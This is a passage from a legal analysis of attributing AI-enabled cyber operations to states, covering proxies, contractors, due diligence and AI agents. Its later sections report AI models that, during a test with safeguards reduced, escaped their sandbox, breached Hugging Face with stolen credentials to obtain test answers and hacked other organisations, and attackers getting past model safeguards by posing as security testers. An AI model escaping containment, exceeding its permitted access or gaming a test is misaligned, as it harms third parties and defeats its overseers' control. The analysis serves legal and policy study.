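A narrower rule could forbid only state campaigns that hide who is speaking. It would cover a state's AI personas whether or not they persuaded anyone, and foreign broadcasters that use their own names would remain free to operate. *From Non-intervention to Positive Obligations* discusses Elon Musk's public endorsements before Germany's 2025 election, but the rule would not apply to them, because the ban on intervention binds only states, not private people, and Musk spoke openly. Under this rule, a repressive government might accuse anonymous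 critics abroad of being agents of a foreign state, and they could disprove it only by revealing their names.

Democracies would also have to give up some influence operations of their own. Reuters reported in 2024 that the American military had used fake accounts during the pandemic to turn Filipinos against China's Covid vaccine. New Zealand, a close American partner, had said in 2020 that a prolonged disinformation operation that significantly undermined another state's pandemic response might be unlawful intervention.

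## Proving which state was behind an operation

Even a government with a clear legal complaint has to show who acted, because most of its rights against another state, including countermeasures and self-defence, depend on naming the right one. Romania's prosecutor general did not publicly blame Russia for online manipulation in an election until ten months after the vote.

Chen, Coco and colleagues (2025), a group of Chinese and European lawyers, explain in *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* that attribution can mean several things. Technical attribution is forensic work on where an operation came from and how it worked. Political attribution is a government's public statement of blame. Legal attribution treats the conduct as the state's own, and often depends on how closely the state controlled the people involved. Public blame alone does not justify countermeasures.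 There must be a breach of international law that is legally attributable to the government blamed, and the victim can seldom establish this without knowing who the attackers were.

### The evidence investigators use

Investigators look at the infrastructure hackers use, such as servers, internet addresses and the accounts that paid for them. In 2013 Mandiant, an American security company, traced thefts from at least 141 organisations to one group, which it believed was a unit of the Chinese army in Shanghai. In 97 percent of the 1,905 connections Mandiant observed, the hackers used Shanghai addresses and computers set to simplified Chinese. An address alone proves little, because attackers can rent or hijack machines in other countries.

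Programmers reuse their own work, so shared code can connect two attacks, but it can also mislead investigators. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained data that its makers had forged to resemble the work of North Korean hackers. The Russian security company Kaspersky exposed the forgery, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

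Investigators also study the hours hackers work and the language of the comments in their scripts. The choice of targets suggests a motive. A group that reads foreign ministries' email and never asks for money probably works for a government.

The most convincing evidence is often secret. In 2018 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that Dutch intelligence had broken into a Russian hacking group's network in 2014, and into a security camera in the corridor outside its office, which let officers see who came and went. A government with this kind of evidence may be certain who was responsible but unable to convince anyone else without losing its source.

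Investigators also infer a state's involvement from how expensive an operation appears to have been. Stuxnet exploited four previously unknown flaws and sabotaged equipment that few outsiders understood. Kaspersky concluded in 2010 that it must have had a state's support. Mandiant inferred from the size of its suspects' network that they employed dozens, perhaps hundreds, of operators, which also pointed to a government. The assumption about cost is explicit in these cases, but investigators use it to identify an attacker, not to determine what the law forbids.

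### How much proof the law requires

No rule fixes how certain a victim must be before it responds on its own. According to Chen and colleagues, the prevailing view is that a more severe response should require more certainty, so expelling a diplomat needs less proof than a military strike. Governments describe the standard loosely. Germany asks for "a sufficient level of confidence", and Estonia for reasonable rather than absolute certainty. Brazil warns that the difficulty of attribution does not justify lowering the standard.

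The European and Chinese members of the group disagree about whether a state acting alone needs to meet a standard of evidence before it responds to an operation. The Europeans think international law sets no such standard outside courts and similar procedures, so a state that responds against the wrong government bears the legal risk of its mistake. The Chinese members think a state should first meet some minimum standard, though they are unsure whether anyone can define it clearly. Under their view, an accused government could object to a response because the evidence was too thin, even if the accusation later proved true.

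International courts have been more demanding, though they also lack a single standard. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), Britain sued Albania after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, killing more than 40 sailors. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. The International Court of Justice said a victim state unable to gather direct proof on another state's territory should be allowed "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt.

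Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and experts found that its lookouts would have noticed the minelaying. The Court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned shipping, but it did not establish who had laid them. It also refused to presume that Albania knew merely because it controlled the territory. That caution applies even more strongly to computers, because no government can watch every server in its country as Albania watched its coast.

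A weapon's origin may not prove which state used it. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the United States blamed Iran for a mine that damaged one of its warships, citing other mines found nearby with serial numbers that matched known Iranian ones. The International Court of Justice called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". Both Iran and Iraq were laying mines in the Gulf at the time.

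The Court required the most proof in the genocide case *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007). It held that charges of exceptional gravity need "fully conclusive" evidence, and applied the same standard to attribution. It found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica, but did not attribute the genocide to Serbia. It did find that Serbia had failed to prevent it.

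Outside the courts, the main guidance is a 2015 report by a UN group of governmental experts, which says accusations against states "should be substantiated". It adds that the launch of an attack from a state's territory or infrastructure may not be enough to attribute it to that state. Chen and colleagues found that no government that has published its legal position accepts a duty to disclose the evidence for a public accusation. Russia has said governments should not make such accusations without supplying technical evidence.

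Some writers would reverse the burden of proof, so that the state whose computers an attacker used would have to show it was not responsible. The group found no basis for this in existing law. Reversing the burden would also help attackers who route their operations through a third country to cause trouble between its government and the victim's.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that states carried out half of 200 operations, and that an advanced technique appears in 90 percent of the state operations and 10 percent of the others. The technique then appears in 100 operations, 90 of them by states, so seeing it raises the probability that a state was behind an operation from 50 to 90 percent. That probability would fall if the technique became cheap enough for more non-state groups to use.

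If AI lets non-state groups use the technique in 60 percent of their operations, 150 operations use it, and states are still behind 90 of them. The probability that a state was behind any one of these operations falls to 60 percent, although states behave as before.

British intelligence analysts use a published scale on which "highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90 percent and "likely" means 55 to 75 percent, so the same clue would now support a weaker public statement. It might also fail a stricter legal test. A probability of 60 percent meets the preponderance of evidence standard, which means more likely than not, but it would be hard to call it clear and convincing, the next standard up.

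The share of operations run by states may also fall. If AI brings in so many criminals and amateurs that states run only 20 of every 100 operations, the technique will appear in 18 state operations and 48 others. An operation that uses the technique then has about a 27 percent chance of being a state's.

Whether a weaker inference changes a government's behaviour depends on the cost of a mistake. Let B be the benefit of responding to the right state and W the cost of responding to the wrong one. If p is the probability that the accusation is correct, a response is worthwhile only when

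p > W/(B + W).

If responding against the wrong state does four times as much harm as responding against the right one does good, the government needs to be more than 80 percent sure which state was behind the operation before it responds.

Proving which state was responsible is harder when a victim wants to count many small attacks as one armed attack. If the victim is 90 percent sure who was behind each of ten incidents, and the incidents are independent, the chance that it is right about all ten is about 35 percent. At 60 percent certainty, the chance is 0.6 percent. A server or password shared by the incidents would help a great deal, because the victim could then prove one case instead of ten.

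Nobody has measured the percentages in this example for real operations, although reports from 2026 support the direction of the change. Townsend (2026) summarised a Google warning in the headline *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. But some skills remain hard to acquire. The SolarWinds hackers stayed in some networks for months without detection, while the AI tools now in wide use are conspicuous. Patient, quiet work may therefore remain good evidence of state involvement even after clever code no longer is.

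### When states and criminals use the same tools

ARTEX, the free testing tool released in July 2026, provides the best available test of the calculation. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports the FBI's finding that both criminals and states use ARTEX and that it lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against many targets at once.

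Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have abused the tool. Three have links to China and two to North Korea. The sixth, Storm-3358, is financially motivated and began attacking the financial sector in October, according to Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026). Use of ARTEX is therefore weak evidence of which government was involved, or whether any was.

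In late November the CIA and at least two other American spy agencies found that hackers had entered a system they use to analyse public information. The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026) reported that investigators did not know who was responsible, but that early signs, including the use of a tool called ARTEX, suggested China. A Chinese engineer had written ARTEX, but by then anyone could download a copy.

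Officials later became more confident. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 6 December that they thought hackers tied to China were most likely behind several breaches of government networks. SpyCloud, a Texas security company, had shared research from a server that the hackers appeared to have rented. Such a server may link the intrusions to particular people, which a public tool cannot do. Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said that China's hackers are often among the first to adopt a better tool. That may have been a fair reason to suspect China in the summer, but it weakens as more groups adopt ARTEX.

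Three other campaigns show which clues still helped.

| | Vapor Panda | South Korean banks | Schools and universities in Africa and Latin America |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tool | ARTEX | ARTEX | CyberStrikeAI, another free testing tool |
| Language | Instructions in Chinese | Probably a Chinese speaker | Script comments in Chinese |
| Targets | Foreign ministries, defence, chip and telecoms companies | Banks and other financial institutions | Educational institutions |
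| Investigators' conclusion | A known espionage group linked to China | Probably after money; not definitively identified | No known group |

Vapor Panda is CrowdStrike's name for the group that attacked more than 200 organisations in the autumn. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) describes both this campaign and the one against educational institutions. Vapor Panda used a single ARTEX controller against targets in at least 14 countries over 11 days. In one intrusion, its planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. At an illustrative $1 per million tokens, that would cost $1,400, which a criminal or a determined student could afford.

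The targets were more revealing, because a thief has little use for a foreign ministry's files unless a government will buy them. For a Greek government body, the operator also gave the agents a 2022 copy of its mail server's directory and a key that the operator said came from a 2024 email leak. AI can't supply old stolen material, and having it suggests a long interest in the target. But hackers sell such material to each other, so it isn't proof.

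In the calculation above, a second clue can bring the probability that a state was responsible back to 90 percent. If states choose such targets six times as often as other attackers do, and the choice of target is independent of technique, the odds rise from 3:2 to 9:1.

Clues that tend to occur together provide less evidence than independent ones. A Chinese-speaking criminal might use a Chinese tool with a Chinese AI model during Chinese office hours, so an investigator who counted each of these as separate evidence of the Chinese state would be overconfident. These clues help identify the country, but they don't distinguish an intelligence officer from a criminal in the same city.

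In the campaign against educational institutions, Kaspersky found comments in Chinese, use of a Chinese internet service and server restarts mostly during business hours, but it did not connect the attackers to any known group. In November, Google reported a fully automated attack by hackers it described as Russian-speaking, but it did not name a group or state.

Motive is also limited evidence of who was behind an operation. A financial motive doesn't rule out a state, since North Korea steals for revenue. The FBI blamed it for taking about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025. And when attempts cost almost nothing, attackers don't need to choose targets carefully, so investigators can infer less from each choice.

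### More traces, and who holds them

Automation has given investigators some new evidence, because an AI agent needs written instructions and often leaves a record of what it tried, while human hackers keep most plans in their heads. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts in which Vapor Panda's operator stepped in at decision points. Microsoft found that ARTEX by default does nothing to hide its activity and sends unusually large bursts of requests.

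Most of these traces identify the tool rather than who used it. Everyone who runs the same version with the same settings leaves roughly the same traces, and the program may even write the reports. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes three servers that attackers had left exposed, with target lists, logs and command histories on them. On one, the software had produced reports in the same format on at least 19 organisations. Researchers at TrendAI, a security company, learned a great deal about how the attacks worked, but they found no evidence that the three servers shared an operator.

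A transcript sometimes contains clues to the attacker's identity. The attacker in the South Korean bank thefts asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to write a résumé for a security researcher that listed the results of the hacking. The request included an age, a Telegram account and a location in Guangdong province. The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026) reported CrowdStrike's view that these details probably belonged to the attacker, although they could not definitively identify anyone. The same Telegram name had appeared in other hacking activity. Few intelligence officers would make the mistake of including such details. An attacker could also plant a false résumé, as the makers of the Olympic malware planted forged clues. AI makes such forgeries easier because an agent can write its comments in any language.

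CrowdStrike found that session while examining the attacker's tools and infrastructure. AI companies may hold better evidence, including all of a customer's requests, when and from which addresses they were sent, and how the customer paid. Anthropic used its own records to attribute the 2025 campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. But it published few technical details, and outside researchers complained that they could not check the conclusion.

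Company logs also cover only some operations. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so its users choose one. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's, which are cheap and showed no observable safeguards when attackers described the work as security testing. If they used DeepSeek's online service, the logs belong to a company in China, which is unlikely to help prove a case against its own government. If they ran a downloaded copy, no company has logs. CrowdStrike could not even identify the second commercial model that Vapor Panda used.

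Stolen credentials also make the logs misleading. Greig reported that Amazon found groups linked to China that stole login credentials for AI models and used that access to search for more. The logs would then point to an innocent customer, although the requests might still show the hackers' language, aims and methods.

A victim state that cannot obtain records from abroad may be tempted to break in and take them. *Corfu Channel* is a loose precedent. Britain swept the mines from Albanian waters without permission, partly to collect evidence. The Court held that this violated Albania's sovereignty but still relied on the evidence. The European members of Chen and colleagues' group accordingly think that a state may use unlawfully gathered evidence to attribute an attack, though it remains separately responsible for how it obtained that evidence. The Chinese members think the principle of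 good faith generally forbids using such evidence.

AI can also help investigators search the traces by comparing far more logs than a human team could. Chen and colleagues accept this but think it does not change the standard of proof. A government would still have to explain each step from the data to the accused state, and an AI system that named a state without giving reasons would not help it in court.

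### Proposals for an international attribution body

An independent body could examine the evidence and publish a finding, so that others would not have to trust the accuser. The Atlantic Council proposed a multilateral council for attribution and adjudication in 2014. Microsoft suggested in 2016 that experts from governments, companies and universities should investigate the most serious attacks, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. In 2017 researchers at RAND proposed a consortium of independent experts with no government members, so that no state could block a finding.

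None of these proposals has produced a standing body with the power to investigate states, partly because of secrecy. A government whose best proof comes from a camera in a Moscow corridor will not hand it to an international panel. Without such evidence, a panel would have mostly the public clues that shared tools have weakened. Governments with strong intelligence services can already attribute attacks when they want to, and can stay silent when blaming someone would be awkward. An independent finding would take away that choice. States that expect accusations have little reason to let inspectors examine their servers.

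In 2017 a joint team from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) blamed Syria's government for a sarin attack, and Russia then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. The next year, OPCW members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself identify attackers in Syria. International attribution can therefore continue despite a powerful state's opposition. But the OPCW already had a treaty, laboratories and trained inspectors, and no treaty gives any body a comparable role in cyberspace.

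In *The Law & Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (2020), law professor Kristen Eichensehr argued that many separate accusers, including governments, companies and researchers, are better than a single central body. She also wanted customary law to require governments to publish enough evidence for others to check their claims. Such a rule would help most where private investigators can see the same traces, and least where the case rests on a secret source.

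A central body would also be too slow to investigate every small intrusion. The sarin investigation took more than six months to report on one attack, while Vapor Panda attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days. But the body could examine a few of the gravest attacks, where a victim might claim a right to use force and a mistake would do the most damage.

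## When a state answers for proxies, contractors and AI agents

Investigators can identify an attacker with certainty and still be unable to show that a government is responsible. Under the United Nations' 2001 articles on state responsibility, the answer depends on the attacker's relationship to the government. An operation by a military intelligence officer is the state's own act, but one by a criminal gang that the intelligence service merely tolerates usually is not.

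### Whose conduct counts as the state's

Under Article 4, a state answers for its organs, such as ministries, armed forces and intelligence agencies. American prosecutors said in 2020 that Sandworm, the hacking group behind NotPetya, was part of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. If they were right, Russia is responsible for the group's operations. A private group can also become an organ. Chatham House cites a European Court of Human Rights judgment that separatists in eastern Ukraine became organs of the Russian state once they joined its military hierarchy.

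Article 5 covers private bodies that a state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a security company that guards prisoners. The state answers for their conduct only when they are exercising that authority.

Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Law Commission looked for a "real link" between such people and the machinery of the state. A company that a ministry hires to install malware would normally be covered.

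Article 11 applies when a state acknowledges private conduct and adopts it as its own. Nobody proved that Iran had sent the militants who seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, but Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's leader, then approved the occupation and decided to continue it. The International Court of Justice held that his decision turned the occupation into an act of the Iranian state. Approval alone is not enough. In 2017 President Vladimir Putin said that patriotic Russian hackers might in theory have interfered in American elections, but Chatham House doubts that such remarks by themselves would make Russia responsible.

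### Effective control and overall control

Article 8 does not say how much control a state must have. The Court had set a strict standard in the Nicaragua case. The United States had financed, trained and armed the Contras and helped choose their targets. The judges accepted that for at least one period the rebels could not have carried out their most significant operations without this support. But they did not attribute the Contras' abuses to the United States, because nobody had proved that it had effective control of the operations in which the abuses happened. The judgment did hold the United States responsible for the mining of Nicaraguan ports by men whom American officials had paid and instructed.

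In 1999 the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia chose a looser test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. The charges against him depended partly on whether the war in Bosnia was international, and therefore on whether Bosnian Serb forces had fought on behalf of the government in Belgrade. The appeal judges held that a state needs only overall control of an organised armed group. The state must help organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions, as well as finance or equip it, but need not direct each operation.

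The International Court of Justice rejected the looser "overall control" test in its 2007 judgment in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. Serbia had paid many Bosnian Serb officers and supplied their army, but the Court found no proof that it had instructed the perpetrators of the Srebrenica massacre or effectively controlled the operation. The Court thought overall control might help to decide whether a war is international, but that using it to establish state responsibility would stretch the connection between a state and the people who act for it almost to breaking point.

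Antonio Cassese, who had been one of the judges in Tadić's appeal, disagreed with the Court in *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment* (2007), objecting that it had never shown a basis for its stricter test in what states actually do. Most lawyers nevertheless start from effective control when they ask whether a state answers for private hackers. Under that test, a victim of 200 intrusions would in principle have to prove that the state controlled each one.

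### Whether the strict test depended on costly proxies

Chatham House argues that lawyers developed these criteria when proxies fought with guns and tanks, which mostly only states could provide. Hackers can now buy what they need cheaply, without a government's help. This is close to the cost assumption, but the judgments do not support the historical claim. In the Nicaragua case, the judges had ample evidence of American money and training but held that it was not enough to make the United States responsible for the contras' conduct, so they can hardly have expected such evidence to settle the question.

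The functional claim is stronger, because a state that built a proxy army left evidence and usually broke the law by building it. The United States was not held responsible for what the Contras did, but it was held responsible for its own support. Arming and training them was an unlawful use of force, and funding them was unlawful intervention. That support was also hard to hide, since Congress had approved $24 million for the rebels for 1984 alone.

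A government that wants private hackers to attack its rivals may no longer need to supply them. The hackers can download a tool such as ARTEX and rent an AI model. In the autumn of 2026, one intrusion by Vapor Panda, a group linked to China, used perhaps $1,400 of computing. If the government supplied nothing, the victim could not base a complaint on arms or money from the government. The government would also have less power to stop the hackers, because it would have no supplies to cut off.

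Adopting the overall control test would help less than it seems, because the Tadić appeal judges reserved it for organised groups with a structure and a chain of command. For individuals and loose groups, they still required specific instructions or public approval afterwards. Two students running a dozen AI agents may do as much damage as a large hacking unit once did, but they aren't the kind of organised group the judges had in mind.

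Some lawyers want an even lower threshold, sometimes called "soft control". The 2001 articles allow this, since Article 55 lets states create special rules for particular subjects, as *Special Rules of Attribution* explains. Chatham House expects any change to take years, because governments that use proxies benefit from the present rules. A rule based on encouragement would also apply to Ukraine, which, like Russia, has urged civilians to join its cyber operations during the war.

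### Agencies, contractors and hackers the state encourages

The articles give different answers depending on who runs the AI agent and what the government knew or ordered.

| Situation | Main rule | Does the state answer for the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| An intelligence agency runs the agent | Article 4 | Yes |
| A contractor runs it for the agency | Article 5 or 8 | Usually, with doubt if the contractor exceeds its task |
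| A government encourages private hackers and looks away | Article 11 and due diligence | Rarely, though it may answer for its own inaction |
| An agency's agent does harm that nobody ordered | Article 4 | Probably, through the officials who deployed it |

A state agency that runs its own AI agents is the simplest case, and may become a common one. Just Security reports that the American cyber strategy of March 2026 promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for defence and disruption. Nobody would need to prove effective control, because the officers who start the agents are part of the state.

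Private companies normally may not attack computers abroad, so a company that hacks foreign criminals under President Trump's programme of August 2026 arguably exercises governmental authority under Article 5. If it acts on specific instructions, Article 8 also applies.

The choice between the articles matters when an actor exceeds its authority or disobeys orders. Article 7 makes a state responsible for such conduct by its organs and by bodies empowered under Article 5, but not by people who merely act on instructions under Article 8. In its commentary on Article 8, the International Law Commission wrote that a state giving lawful instructions does not generally accept the risk that a contractor will carry them out unlawfully, but may still answer for conduct incidental to the task.

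Suppose the United States orders a contractor to disable a ransomware gang's server, and the contractor's AI agent also wipes a hospital's records on the same machine. Under Articles 5 and 7, the United States would be responsible for the hospital's loss. Under Article 8 alone, US lawyers could argue that the contractor had exceeded its instructions. The hospital's government would reply that damage to a shared machine was incidental to the task, and this seems the better argument.

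A French view published by Just Security holds that other countries should not allow private hack-back at all. The Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* argues that in wartime a government cannot outsource its legal obligations to the companies that supply its AI, so it has to write what it needs into their contracts.

A government that only encourages private hackers is much harder to hold responsible. Paying them, suggesting targets or tolerating their attacks does not amount to effective control. Chatham House thinks Russia would probably not be responsible under Article 8 for LockBit, a ransomware business based there, although the facts of each attack would matter.

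The CIA gave the Contras a manual on guerrilla warfare that advised "neutralizing" local officials. In the Nicaragua case, the Court held that the United States had encouraged breaches of the laws of war by distributing the manual, but it did not attribute the resulting abuses to the United States. By analogy, a government that published a hacking tool with a list of suggested targets might be responsible for encouraging attacks but not for every attack that followed. The precedent is strongest in wartime, when states have a specific duty not to encourage such abuses. In peacetime, the victim would usually have to rely on the state's duty of due diligence.

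### Agents that depart from their task

Most scholars who have considered the question treat an AI agent as a tool of whoever deploys it. Software has no legal personality, so it cannot owe obligations to a state. It would also be strange if a government could avoid responsibility by giving an officer's job to a program.

*State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, by Bérénice Boutin, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, starts from the principle that a state acts only through people. Lawyers must therefore find a human act or omission that helped to cause the breach, and with AI the person who acted or failed to act may not be the operator.

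If a soldier uses image recognition to help identify a target that he can also see, his decision to fire is enough to attribute the attack to the state. An air defence system in automatic mode gives its operator almost no time to intervene, so the relevant conduct is the decision to switch it on and the limits that commanders set for it. When a system recommends targets faster than an operator can check them, his approval may be a formality, and Boutin would look to the officials who adopted the system. The state answers for the conduct in all three cases because these people work for it.

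Boutin also considers a future system so independent that no human decision explains what it did. Lawyers could treat it as an agent of the state acting on instructions under Article 8. She finds this problematic because it implies that software has agency of its own. This approach would also bring back the effective control test, so a state could argue that it was not responsible because it had left the software unsupervised.

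State responsibility does not generally require intent, as Boutin notes, although a few rules, such as the ban on genocide, do. It does require human conduct, which includes deciding to release an AI agent. Balsillie Papers' *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* therefore goes too far on attribution when it argues that sovereignty, attribution and due diligence all depend on identifiable human intent.

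Some departures from an assigned task are harder to attribute to the state than others. Suppose an agency tells an AI agent to copy a foreign ministry's files, and the agent also deletes the ministry's backups to hide the theft. If an officer did this against orders, the state would still be responsible under Article 7, and there seems to be little reason to treat the state differently because the agency used software.

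Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent leaves an internal test and attacks a company in a country that no official had in mind. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* says that agents' actions are not directly attributable to a state, and that states are usually responsible for foreseeable harm but not for an agent's unpredictable behaviour. Boutin would attribute the intrusion to the state through the conduct of the officials who ran the system without checking its reliability.

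Part of the disagreement comes from combining two questions. Attribution concerns whose conduct caused the harm. Whether anyone could have foreseen the harm matters to some of the rules the conduct may have broken. Marques would treat harm from a system's predictable behaviour as foreseeable if the state had deployed the system without adequate testing, safeguards or supervision.

A state could also plead force majeure, which excuses a breach that an irresistible force or unforeseen event made unavoidable. The usual example is a storm that blows a military aircraft into foreign airspace. The plea fails if the state helped cause the situation or accepted the risk of it, so a state would have a weak case if one of its agencies built an AI agent to break into computers and then lost control of it.

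The state might also become responsible later. Suppose the agent copies itself to a rented server abroad and keeps running after the agency shuts down the original. If the agency's officials know this and don't warn the countries at risk, their silence is an omission by state organs. Those countries could complain about it even if they could not prove that the escape itself broke a rule.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

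In July 2026, OpenAI, a private company, disclosed that its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of hacking ability (OpenAI, 2026). The company had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure their full capabilities.

The test environment had no direct internet access. Its only connection was a program that let the models install software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in it, moved through OpenAI's research systems and reached a machine that was online. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and used stolen credentials and other unknown flaws to take them from its production database. OpenAI concluded that the models went to extreme lengths for the narrow goal of solving the test.

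According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the intruder planted a dataset that ran hidden code when Hugging Face's systems processed it. The intruder then collected passwords and access keys and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as the intruder.

Accounts differ on when OpenAI could have known. HSF Kramer wrote that OpenAI learned of the problem only after Hugging Face's announcement, but OpenAI says its security team found the unusual activity itself. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool had raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided not to stop the test. The models also reached a customer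 of the technology company Modal Labs and used exposed credentials to enter accounts on several other services.

Other cases followed quickly, and by the end of July Anthropic had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). By late September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of security incidents (Mills, 2026, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*). Some of these incidents may not be intrusions, so the figure cannot be read as a count of break-ins.

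Some AI agents have reached government websites. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model, told to invent and carry out tasks on random web pages, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site, which marked it as spam. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the US Education Department's civil rights office.

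### If the victim had been abroad

The victims named so far in the OpenAI case were private companies, and Hugging Face is based in the United States. Suppose instead that the models had broken into a Belgian hospital network and delayed patients' treatment.

Belgium could not attribute the attack to the United States. OpenAI is not an organ of the American government, and no law empowers it to exercise governmental authority when it tests its products. No official instructed or controlled the intrusion, and the government would be unlikely to adopt it as its own. If an American agency had commissioned the test, the agency's instructions would cover the test, but OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the escape went far beyond it.

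Without a breach by the United States, Belgium could not take countermeasures. It could open a criminal investigation, ask Washington for help, or respond with unfriendly but lawful measures. If the attack were still endangering patients, Belgium might disable a server abroad and plead necessity, which does not require the harm to come from a state. It would have to show that nothing else would work and that the action would not seriously damage another state's essential interests.

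The hospital might do better in an ordinary court, although the law there is also unsettled. HSF Kramer notes that the main British hacking offence requires a person who knows the access is unauthorised, which is hard to apply when the software chose the target. A compensation claim for careless testing faces fewer difficulties, because a court would examine the company's precautions. Hugging Face decided not to sue for now, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*.

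The most dangerous period might have been the one before anyone knew the source of the attack. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it learned that the models were OpenAI's. For five days after Hugging Face announced the attack, the public knew that it was skilled and highly automated but not who was behind it. A government in Hugging Face's position during a crisis with a rival might have blamed the rival and retaliated.

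Canada has come closest to facing this problem. Transluce reported that AI agents had made crude and apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June 2026. It saw similarities to activity it had traced to OpenAI but did not confidently attribute the attempts to the company. The Canadian government learned of them from Transluce on 28 September and found no sign that its systems had been compromised.

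OpenAI briefed Canadian officials, and the matter remained between the government and the company. Canada had suffered no evident harm, so under its own view of sovereignty it would have had little to complain about even if a state had run the agents. It also could not easily have accused Washington of failing to prevent the attempts, because both governments, according to Chatham House, deny that due diligence is a binding rule of customary law in cyberspace.

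### What a state must do about attacks from its territory

Under the due diligence rule, a state answers for its own failure to act, so the victim does not have to prove that the state controlled the attacker. The modern rule comes from the *Corfu Channel* case, which concerned mines that British warships struck in Albanian waters in 1946. The International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to other states' rights, so Albania was liable even though nobody had proved who laid the mines.

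States disagree about whether the duty of due diligence applies in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts included it among eleven voluntary norms, saying that states "should not" knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful cyber acts. Most governments that have published a position since then regard due diligence as binding in cyberspace, as do the European Union and the African Union. The United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand do not accept that it has become customary law. France and Switzerland go furthest in support of the duty, saying that a victim state may take countermeasures against a state that breaches it.

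Even supporters of the duty disagree about what it requires. Some would demand proof that the government knew about the attack, and others would accept proof that it should have known. Some think the duty includes prevention, while others limit it to stopping an attack that has come to light. The duty is to make a reasonable effort, so a poor country with few specialists owes less than a rich one.

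In 1946, Albanian lookouts reported the British ships almost two hours before the first explosion, and the Court thought that was long enough for Albania to warn them. But an AI-run intrusion can be over before an official has read the complaint. One group linked to China gained privileged access to some cloud accounts in less than three hours.

Suppose attackers rent a server, use it for six hours and then move to another in the same country. A campaign that ran continuously for 11 days, as long as Vapor Panda's, would use 44 servers. If each victim complained at once and the host government took 24 hours to disconnect a server, it would disconnect every server after the attackers had left it. If it took three hours, it would halve the attackers' working time. A government could therefore comply with a rule that requires only a prompt response to each complaint and still fail to protect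 the victims.

The host government would find it harder to claim ignorance after the tenth complaint about the same attackers. A court could reasonably hold that it knew about the campaign, even if it did not know which server they would use next. The reasonable step would be to investigate who was renting the servers, or to make hosting companies check their customers. That is closer to prevention than some governments accept, and it again raises the concern that a demanding duty would put weaker states constantly in breach.

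The duty achieves little when a government does not want to comply, as in Russia. Chatham House finds no sign that Moscow investigates the large amount of cybercrime that starts there. The duty may do more in countries that would like to help but lack specialists or a contact who answers quickly. The UN has set up a directory of national contacts to help with the second problem.

### Whether the duty reaches states that host AI developers

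*Governing AI Agents Globally* suggests that a state may have to take care to prevent harm from AI agents that companies develop and deploy on its territory, whether the harm comes from misuse or malfunction. The International Court of Justice gave this reasoning some support in the Bosnian genocide case. It held that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide, although it did not control the killers, because it had influence over them and knew of a serious risk. The duty depended on a state's capacity to influence events, and Bosnia did not have to prove that Serbian action would have prevented the genocide. But the Court was interpreting the Genocide Convention and said it was not laying down a general duty of prevention.

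The United States has shown that it can influence its AI companies. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe a 2026 export-control directive that ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models for all foreign nationals, which in practice disabled them for every customer. A government that can do that would struggle to claim that it had no means of making a company contain its tests. However, having this power does not mean that the government knows what happens inside a company. OpenAI's staff saw a warning on 27 June, but nothing shows that American officials did.

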